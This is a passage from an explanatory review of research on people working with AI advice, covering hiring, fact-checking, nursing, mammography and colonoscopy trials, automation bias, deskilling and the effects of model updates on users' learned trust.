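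He also estimates that following the better algorithm more often lowered people's confidence-weighted scores. This estimate assumes that the choice of algorithm affected scores only by changing how often people followed it. But the two groups also received advice of different quality and spent different amounts of time on it, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of following the algorithm more often.

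### Too much trust or too little?

Jason Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better algorithm would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right 74% of the time. Recruiters using the weaker algorithm neither raised nor lowered its accuracy. Collins concludes that the recruiters intervened too much, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

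Recruiters with the better algorithm got 25.6% of decisions wrong, while the algorithm itself was wrong on about 15%. Even if they had accepted every one of its errors, more than 10 percentage points of their error rate must have come from overruling it when it was right. For recruiters with the perfect algorithm, all errors came from overruling it. They had been told in the instructions that its recommendations were correct in more than 99% of cases, but they still rejected about one in seven.

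If "following" means making the same yes-or-no decision as the algorithm, the figures also give an estimate of the catch rate, the share of the algorithm's errors that recruiters overturned. Recruiters with the better algorithm caught about half of its errors and overturned about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Those with the weaker algorithm caught about 95% of its errors and overturned nearly a third of its correct recommendations. The 95% catch rate is hard to believe, because recruiters were right 72% of the time by themselves and the instructions described the algorithm's mistakes as close calls. The averages are regression estimates and the accuracy figures are rounded, so they may not fit together exactly. Still, they suggest that recruiters missed a larger share of the better algorithm's errors, as Dell'Acqua predicted, but lost more accuracy by rejecting correct recommendations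 than by missing errors.

People can reject advice even when they know it is good. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group followed recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than another. Participants knew that the recommendations were 85% accurate, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

Collins also noticed that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They said the better algorithm had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". The company was "very pleased" with the candidates the better algorithm had selected, but only "pleased" with those the weaker one had selected. Any of these phrases could have changed how hard people worked. Collins suspects the words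 mattered more than the numbers, since people tend not to react very differently to 75% and 85%.

The recruiters can't have learned much about the difference from practice either. Over eight applications, the weaker algorithm would be right six times on average and the better one 6.8 times. Most of what recruiters believed about their algorithm must have come from the description. If its wording causes the problem, an employer can fix the problem by rewriting a paragraph, without giving up any accuracy. That is true even if better algorithms usually come with warmer descriptions, as companies praise their better products more.

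Collins guesses that the accuracy difference would not show up in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. That seems right. Recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those with no AI, although this difference was not significant. Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, wrongly says that they made worse decisions.

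The experiment gives good evidence that most of the better algorithm's extra accuracy did not carry over to the final decisions. The p-value implies that switching from the weaker to the better algorithm changed recruiters' accuracy by between roughly −4 and +2 points, although the algorithm itself had improved by 10 points. Merali found a similar result with consultants and analysts, whose assisted work stayed at the same quality as their models improved.

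### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a similar decision. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

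People made less effort when the AI was confident. They searched less, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. But the reduced effort explains little of the lost accuracy. The researchers estimated the quality of people's own evidence, apart from the AI's, and found that seeing the AI's estimates made it only slightly worse. The clearest loss, of 2.7 percentage points, was on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

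Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence reduced their accuracy more than their distrust of the AI did. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would have raised it by only 0.1. As a result, people did worse than the AI alone whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. Between those values they did better than the AI. When its estimate was 50% and it could only have guessed, they judged 62% of statements correctly.

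The researchers then tested different ways of dividing the work on new participants, who judged 80,000 statements in all.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its estimates | 74.9% |

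Automating only the cases where the AI was confident worked better than automating every case or leaving every decision to people. Showing people the AI's estimates on the remaining cases made no significant difference.

This experiment also shows when a better AI would make the pair worse. A better AI gives fewer middling estimates and more extreme ones. Suppose it replaces a batch of 70% estimates with equal numbers of 50% and 90% estimates. The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model, with *C* at 0.2, studies every case rated 70% or 50% and gets them all right. She accepts the 90% cases unchecked and gets a tenth of them wrong, so her accuracy on the batch falls from 100% to 95%.

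The fact-checkers did not behave like this, because their accuracy never dropped sharply at the point where they relaxed. They were right on about 67% of statements the AI rated at 65%. If a better AI rated two-thirds of those statements at 57% and the rest at 81%, the fact-checkers would be right on about 69% of them overall. Their accuracy curve bends upward like this across all or nearly all of the range, so more informative estimates should help the human-AI pair on average.

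In the 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict what would happen with a web-connected GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who see the AI's estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

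People working with GPT-5.6 Sol are about nine points more accurate than people working with GPT-4o, the opposite of what Dell'Acqua predicted. But while people slightly improve GPT-4o's answers, they make Sol's worse by more than three points. When they handle only the uncertain cases, they add just 0.3 points to Sol's accuracy alone. They might add even less with better data, since the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

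Nobody tested people with Sol, so these are predictions, which assume that people respond to an estimate of 90% from Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o. They don't account for people relaxing because the model has a good reputation or because they haven't seen it fail for months. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters and most people at work. The predictions are therefore good evidence that confident estimates by themselves don't make the pair worse, but they provide little evidence about complacency that builds up over time.

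### When the pair beats its better half

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone, but the result differed greatly depending on which was better. The pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better algorithm fit the second pattern, and so would the fact-checkers with Sol.

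The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can recognise most birds can tell when a program has named the wrong one, but someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has no good way to decide which of the program's verdicts to overrule. If this is right, improving a model past the level of its user makes each of the user's corrections more likely to be a mistake, even if the user is as careful as before. The pair may still get better, since the model's advice is better.

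Human-AI pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options, as recruiters do when they accept or reject a candidate. They did 0.19 standard deviations better when creating something, such as text or images, but this could be chance because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

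Berger and colleagues think that explanations fail when people never find out whether the AI was right. In their reanalysis of the same studies, pairs with explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. Pairs with both did 0.30 better, though the margin of error includes zero. No study in the collection varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it's plausible that Dell'Acqua's recruiters would do better with regular feedback than they did on 32 applications without any.

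### Taking the recruiter out

If accuracy is all that matters, an employer with the better algorithm does better without the recruiter, getting 85% of decisions right instead of 74%. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may do better with a lower-quality algorithm that keeps people engaged, but on this task a recruiter using one would get only 75% right, so the worse algorithm makes sense only if a person has to make the decision.

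Firms could also pay recruiters to stay alert, and Dell'Acqua thinks stronger incentives might help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why this gets expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each correct result, and checking a result takes effort worth $1 to her. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, skipping the checks costs her a quarter of her pay, so the firm must pay at least $4 per result to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the firm must pay at least $100. It might rationally accept the AI's occasional failures instead, or choose a less reliable AI that is cheaper to supervise. Bastani and Cachon also find that oversight costs less when people can tell which tasks the AI is likely to get wrong, because they can check only those.

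Real hiring gives more reason to keep a person involved than Dell'Acqua's task did. His recruiters predicted a maths score from survey data, and software engineers had built the algorithms to predict that score from the same survey. An employer also cares about things that no test has measured. Dell'Acqua notes that applicants can use websites to help get their CVs past screening software, and that a person may be able to spot this. If applicants use such websites, an algorithm's accuracy on old applications would overstate its accuracy on new ones. But none of this shows that recruiters catch such problems, and in the experiment they were poor at knowing when to step in.

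Employers can also give people work other than checking the AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. More offers are not necessarily better hires. After these interviews, the recruiters judged candidates on material the AI had gathered, without an AI verdict to accept or overrule. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than 100, that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone, but there were too few experiments to be sure.

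In another design, the person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, on ten datasets. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it only 34% of the time. The tiebreaker was no better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, so the gain came from using more of its right ones. That gain would be largest with an accurate AI, but the design does little about the errors that remain.

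Giving people only the cases where the AI is uncertain, as in the fact-checking experiment, works if they know something the AI doesn't. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw the model's top two answers to questions where it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions the model got right, but made no significant difference on the 76 of 122 it got wrong.

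It also works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's estimates because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers, but an employer who rejects a candidate rarely finds out whether that person would have done the job well.

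## Nurses and cancer screeners working with AI

Hospitals usually find out whether a patient had an emergency or developed cancer, whereas employers rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have done. Medical researchers can therefore check both the clinician's decisions and the AI's advice against what happened. Wrong AI advice has badly misled nurses and doctors in experiments with selected cases, but clinicians have often done better with AI than without it in trials with real patients.

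### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

In June 2025, engineering researchers at Ohio State University published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* of an AI that warns nurses when a patient may soon need emergency care. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. Depending on the experimental condition, participants saw no AI help, the AI's percentage estimate of how likely an emergency was, AI notes highlighting the relevant data, or both. They always saw a chart of the patient's vital signs and lab results.

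The nurses rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rating was high for a patient who went on to have an emergency and low for one who didn't. Nurses who saw the AI's predictions did 53% to 67% better than nurses without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages measure how much worse the nurses' ratings became, not the share of patients they got wrong, so they can exceed 100%. Suppose a nurse working alone rates her concern for an emergency patient at 7 and for a stable patient at 3. If misleading predictions change those ratings to 4.6 and 5.4, the emergency patient goes from 4 points ahead to 0.8 points behind, a fall of 120%. A figure of 120% could also mean that her ratings moved further from the ideal ones. If the ideal ratings were 10 and 0, each of hers would go from 3 points off to 6.6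 points off, giving the emergency patient 3.4 and the stable one 6.6. In either case, she would probably go to the wrong bedside first. Morey and colleagues report that nurses with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

The losses (about 108%) were larger than the gains (about 60%), but if every case were one of these two extremes, the AI would still help on average as long as fewer than roughly one case in three was misleading. The average wouldn't show which patients lost out. Nurses without AI easily judged some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but nurses who saw its misleading predictions got these cases wrong, even though the two seemed to have complementary strengths and should have covered each other's weaknesses.

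Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how nurses thought about the patients. They don't think the nurses were slacking or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. Their follow-up analyses suggest that nurses couldn't reliably tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The notes by themselves gave nurses no verdict to copy, yet had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions, which supports the researchers' conclusion. A nurse can work hard and still reach the wrong conclusion by concentrating on the highlighted numbers.

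Other results look more like simple deference. When nurses saw both the prediction and the notes, the notes made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), this was true even when the notes didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". But a nurse who barely looked at the chart would also miss wrong predictions, so missing them doesn't rule out reduced effort. Timing the nurses, as Dell'Acqua timed his recruiters, would help separate the two explanations.

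Most participants were undergraduates doing the exercise for a course, and none could examine or talk to the patient. Working nurses might notice signs that the chart doesn't show. But they also have many patients and constant alarms, which leave less time to question a red bar.

### Joint Activity Testing

The nurse study used a method called Joint Activity Testing, which the same laboratory has been developing since 2020. The researchers first collect cases with known outcomes, on which the AI's performance ranges from good to mediocre to bad. People then work through the cases with and without the AI. The researchers plot the pair's performance against the difficulty of the cases and look for the point where it collapses. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls a sudden collapse "brittleness".

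An improvement in average accuracy can hide brittleness. Suppose nurses judge 85 of 100 cases correctly alone and 90 with an AI. The AI is right on 90 of the cases and wrong on the other ten. With its help, nurses might have gone from 77 to 88 correct on the first group and from eight to two on the second. A hospital that looked only at the average would adopt the tool without learning that its nurses now miss eight of the AI's ten errors.

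The test measures how well people cope with each kind of case, but to calculate a joint error rate, a hospital also needs to know how often each kind occurs. If the hospital installs a better model, it has to look for misleading cases again, because the new model may fail on different patients. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, hope to extrapolate from the results to untested situations. This extrapolation is probably the least certain part of the method, since performance can decline gradually across all the tested cases and then collapse on a slightly harder one.

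Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers propose for AI in safety-critical work. Developers should measure people and AI together and include cases where the AI performs poorly. The researchers also warn against fixing each failure found in testing and then calling the system safe, because the tests will have missed some failures and the fixes can introduce more. They would rather help staff notice and recover from unexpected errors.

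This kind of testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and experts have to plan it. Most of the laboratory's projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The team is writing software to make the tests cheaper, so developers can run them while they can still afford to change the design.

### People rely more on an accurate AI

All the nurses used the same algorithm, so the study compares that algorithm's good predictions with its bad ones, not a better model with a worse one. Whether a better model would mislead the nurses more depends partly on whether they would trust it more, and experiments on simpler tasks suggest they would.

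Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people recruited online to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw identical predictions from the model, but the researchers told different people that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. People's final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time when they had heard 60%, and about 82% when they had heard 95%. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. After that, the stated accuracy still had an effect, but a smaller one. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

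In another experiment by Yin and colleagues, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, depending on the participant. Everyone then saw the same predictions on another 20 cases, of which 80% were right. The better the model had done at first, the more often people followed it later. A more capable model gives its users a longer run of correct answers, and they then accept more of its answers, a link that the nurse study lacks. Some of the answers they accept will presumably be wrong, though the experiment measured agreement with all the model's predictions, not just the wrong ones.

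People also pay more to use an AI that they have seen make fewer mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the AI failed for them as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so their bids fell less than a third as much as its value. Participants had to write the AI's instructions, so they may also have expected to cause some failures themselves.

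How developers describe an AI's accuracy also matters. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested people who classified cell samples with an AI's help. On one type of sample where the AI gave bad advice, people who were told it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time. The error rate was 20% for people who were told it was "80% correct" and 29% for people who were given no information. This fits Collins's suspicion that wording affected Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

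But greater reliance doesn't have to cancel the benefit of a better AI. Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates nurses' errors using nine data points from speed-dating experiments, including two of Yin's. In the simulation, the final error rate is the AI's error rate times the share of its advice that the nurse follows. That share rises by only about two percentage points for every ten-point gain in accuracy. The table below shows the results for a new nurse doing moderately complex work, with the middle column calculated from Tajima's formula.

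| AI's accuracy | Advice the nurse follows | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 70% | 75% | 22% |
| 90% | 80% | 8% |

Errors fall with each row of the table, so Tajima finds no "dangerous middle" where improving the AI makes things worse. The AI is wrong a fifth as often at 90% accuracy as at 50%. To cancel this gain, nurses would have to accept its errors five times as often, which is impossible if they already accept 70% of them.

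A better AI is more dangerous where people start out catching nearly every error, as the attentive driver of the early car did, because the share they miss can then rise a lot. In Morey's study, nurses using AI misjudged some cases that they judged easily without it.

Tajima's data come from single sessions in which laypeople guessed about other people's dates, so they can't show how months of good advice affect a nurse. Accuracy also explains only about a third of the variation in reliance. And the simulation assumes people are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, although a skilled nurse should be able to follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

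### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each examination, which consists of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also had the AI's findings to help them decide.

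*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of an early safety check on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists using AI called back 2.2% of women for further tests, compared with 2.0% for those without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

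Later results were clearer. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading by 44%. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign that women benefited, since screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm.

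Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear, are a better test of what radiologists miss. Some grow quickly after the screening, but others were already visible on the mammogram. In the latest MASAI results, interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers designed the comparison only to show that AI support was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

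Interval cancers apparently didn't increase in MASAI, even though one radiologist instead of two read most of the examinations that the AI scored as low risk. They should have increased if radiologists had become careless with these examinations, so the trial is strong evidence that any complacency was too small to outweigh the AI's benefits. But it compared an AI with no AI, so it can't show whether a better AI would help more.

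*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* comes closer to that question by comparing the version of the software that MASAI used with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, giving the highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. It was no better at recognising interval cancers, which came to light only after screening, and gave the highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

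Under MASAI's reading rules, the upgrade would also mean that the examinations scored 1 to 9, which a single radiologist reads, contain 6.5% of detectable cancers instead of 12.9%. She would have fewer cancers to miss, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer. More of these cancers would get through only if she missed more than twice the share she missed before. That seems unlikely if she still reads carefully, but the comparison covered only the software's scores, not how radiologists respond to them.

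### When the AI's reading is wrong

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how much a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

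| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though even they got most of these images wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases where the AI was right would not learn which of them could catch the AI's errors.

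The problem is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment. The suggestions were wrong on nearly a third of the 40 images, no real patient depended on the answer, and a wrong rating isn't always a missed cancer. But the radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions even though the frequent errors gave them more reason to be suspicious than they would have with a good AI.

False alarms on brain scans had a similar effect on beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clearly normal without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clearly normal with or without the AI. Morey and colleagues, by contrast, write that years of experience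 don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Nine readers are too few to settle whether experience protects against these errors, and the experts in Dratsch's study had only limited protection.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The studies so far cover people while they are using an AI. A doctor who uses one for months may also get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did when they stopped running the plant by hand. That would matter when the AI is unavailable or misses something the doctor then has to spot unaided.

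In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that in trials, the software consistently increases the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth. The review adds that many of the extra growths are tiny, and that nobody yet knows whether finding them prevents deaths from cancer.

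In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after, when the centres were using AI for some other patients.

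The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never got the software. Changes in the patients, the workload or the time of year could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have been able to see the growths as well as ever but have come to expect a prompt from the software. If so, they might recover quickly once they stopped using it.

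Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested this more directly in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

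| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor gained lasting benefit.

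This trial is better evidence than the Polish study on whether doctors lose skill, because it followed the same people through a planned sequence. But it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their normal progress could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in spotting tiny ones, where the software helps most.

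AI might even improve training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, some trained with AI and some without, and found that those trained with it later got better results. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily account for this. Overall, the evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI is weaker than the Polish result alone suggests, but no study has yet followed doctors who used AI for most of their careers.

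### Why the AI helps in some settings and misleads in others

The results differ partly because of how researchers chose the cases. Morey and Dratsch made sure that people saw plenty of bad advice, while MASAI's radiologists saw mostly correct AI assessments of ordinary women's mammograms. The same tool can therefore improve average results across a population and still badly mislead people in the few cases where it fails.

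*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways to use AI with mammograms: replacing one of the two readers, sorting the examinations by risk, or advising the radiologist before she decides. Advice before the decision has the most opportunity to change her judgement. Morey's nurses and Dratsch's radiologists both got advice this way, as a single verdict. MASAI's radiologists also saw the AI's findings, but much of the benefit may have come from sorting, which gave high-risk examinations a second reader and saved time on the rest.

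Sorting may bias radiologists. If they know that a pile contains many cancers, they may unconsciously become quicker to call something suspicious, and presumably slower if it contains few. A trial called ScreenTrustCAD avoided influencing the first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high enough risk score, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, though it saves no reading time. The radiologists didn't know what the AI had found, so a cancer it missed could not make them less alert.

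Asking clinicians for their own judgement first may also limit the damage from wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases, giving their own answer to each before seeing the AI's. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points, far less than the gap in Dratsch's experiment, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. But correct advice raised accuracy by only 3 points, so people who keep their first answer also miss some of the AI's help.

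Skilled clinicians have less to gain from AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists were right 90.1% of the time alone and 90.6% with AI, and the more accurate ones tended to gain less. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. For experts, even a small increase in the errors they accept could cancel the benefit.

It also matters whether the clinician can check the advice. When software draws a box around a possible polyp, the doctor can look at that spot and decide within seconds. A nurse who sees a 10% risk of an emergency has nothing specific to check, and would have to reassess the whole patient to find out whether the figure is wrong. A doctor also has no specific spot to check when the software misses a polyp, and will find it only if she is still searching the rest of the screen herself.

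## Model updates that break what users have learned

A doctor who uses the same AI for a year can learn which of its predictions to trust and check only the rest. This is an efficient way to catch errors only while the AI keeps making them on the same kinds of cases. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a program that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will soon be back in hospital. The doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

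Suppose an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user knows which 20 it gets wrong and fixes them, so no errors remain. An update raises the model's accuracy to 88%. The new model gets 16 of those 20 cases right but gets 8 of the other 80 wrong. A user who keeps the old habit still checks the same 20 cases, fixing the four remaining errors, and accepts the other 80, including the eight new errors. The model makes 12 errors instead of 20, but the error rate of the user and model together rises from zero to 8%.

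Compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the updated model also gets right. Here it is 72/80, or 0.9. For a user who fixes all the old model's errors and accepts everything else,

errors let through = old accuracy × (1 − compatibility)

which gives 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. The new model's accuracy isn't in the formula, although it limits how low compatibility can go. A model that is right on 88 of these cases could have anywhere from no new errors to 12, so its compatibility could be anything from 0.85 to 1. Users can't tell which from the accuracy figure.

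### A game with an AI that changes

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with a game. Online workers inspected boxes with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each box as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press "compute" to get the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers chose the true answers at random, so players could not get better at judging boxes themselves, only at recognising when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever a box was both blue and square.

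At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time. Players who always accepted its labels or always computed would break even on average. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 320 cents per 100 boxes.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the rule for when it failed stayed the same. In the compatible group, the rule became narrower; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small, blue, square boxes. In the incompatible group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. The compatible update improved players' results, but the incompatible one left them worse off than no update would have. Scores in the incompatible group dropped after the change, then levelled off as players learned the new rule.

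The payoffs made this result likely. Suppose none of Marvin's new errors overlap with the old ones. A player who sticks to the old rule then accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100 boxes, and earns 20 cents instead of 320. Once she has learned the new rule, she earns 340 cents, only 20 more than before the update. With 75 boxes left, she would have to learn the new rule in fewer than five boxes to earn more than she would have without the update. A longer game might have favoured the update. But players also found out after every box whether they were right, which makes relearning much easier than in most jobs.

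### Failures that are easy to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that people learned a model's competence boundary more easily when it could be described with few features and when the model always failed on the wrong side of it, rather than only sometimes.

Consistency helps even a player who already knows the boundary. Suppose one version of Marvin always fails on a particular fifth of the boxes, and another fails half the time on a particular two-fifths. Both are 80% accurate. With the first, she computes 20 boxes in 100 and earns 320 cents. With the second, she computes 40 and earns only 240. She has to compute all 40 because relying on Marvin for them would give her an even chance of winning 4 cents or losing 16, which loses money on average.

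People who understand a model's failures can sometimes prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers had made AIs fail in specific situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked this out could use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict. Few language models fail in such a regular way, and users often have to guess at the pattern from a handful of answers.

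### Training a model to keep its right answers

Ordinary training penalises an error equally whether or not the old model also made it, so a new model may get cases wrong that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues measured this on three tasks, which were predicting whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a borrower will default. For each task they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was always better at ranking people by risk, but its compatibility, the share of the first model's correct answers that it also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. Most real updates probably do less damage, since a model trained on only 200 examples must get many cases right by luck.

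The researchers then added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on the examples the old model got right)

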